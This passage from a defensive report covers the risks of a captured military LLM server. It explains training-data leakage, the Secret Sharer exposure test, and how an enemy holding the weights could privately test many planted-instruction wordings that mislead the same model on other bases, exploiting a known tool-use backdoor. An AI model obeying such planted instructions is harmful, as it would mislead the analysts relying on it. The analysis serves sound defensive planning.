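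Evidence on adapters is somewhat reassuring. In *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues found that small models retrained with small adapters leaked less to known attacks than those with a retrained final layer. But none of this work tested a 70B model with an adapter trained on military documents. An adapter's small size doesn't rule out a leak either, since 0.41 GB is as much space as roughly 800 books of plain text take up.

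An army can measure the risk before the server leaves the depot, using a method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 in *The Secret Sharer*. Staff add an invented sentence to the training data, such as one that puts a fictitious depot at a random six-figure grid reference. After training, they have the model rate how likely it finds each of the million possible references and note where the planted one ranks. The leak, in bits, is

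exposure = log2(number of possibilities) − log2(rank)

If the planted reference ranks 500,000th, its exposure is one bit and the model leaks practically nothing. At tenth place the exposure is 16.6 bits, and a captor who ran the same test for a real depot would have only ten places left to search. High exposure is a good reason to train on fewer repetitions of each document or to keep the most secret documents only in the index. Headquarters can delete documents there one at a time, and erasing a key makes them unreadable.

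**Preparing deceptive inputs.** Captured weights also help an enemy write documents that mislead the same model on other bases. Suppose that 1% of possible wordings of a planted instruction would mislead the model. An enemy without the weights has a 1% chance of success with each planted report, and an analyst may notice the failures. An enemy with a copy can test 500 wordings in private and has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The army has no logs of these tests. The enemy can also use the model's internal calculations to guide the search, which usually takes fewer attempts than guessing.

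The enemy could do all this with an unmodified open-weight model before capturing anything, provided it knew which model the army had chosen. With a captured server, it can confirm that choice and also obtain the adapter, the standing instructions and the format in which the server presents documents to the model. A trick that works on the enemy's copy is then much more likely to work on the army's model. The enemy would also learn the tool names and formats that a backdoor like Liu and Yan's depends on.

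Replacing the adapter and the standing instructions on the remaining servers makes a captor's prepared trick less reliable, but the trick may still work because the base model is the same. Until headquarters has tested the replacement against planted instructions, the other bases should have an analyst read captured documents in the original. Those bases can keep using the model for repair manuals.
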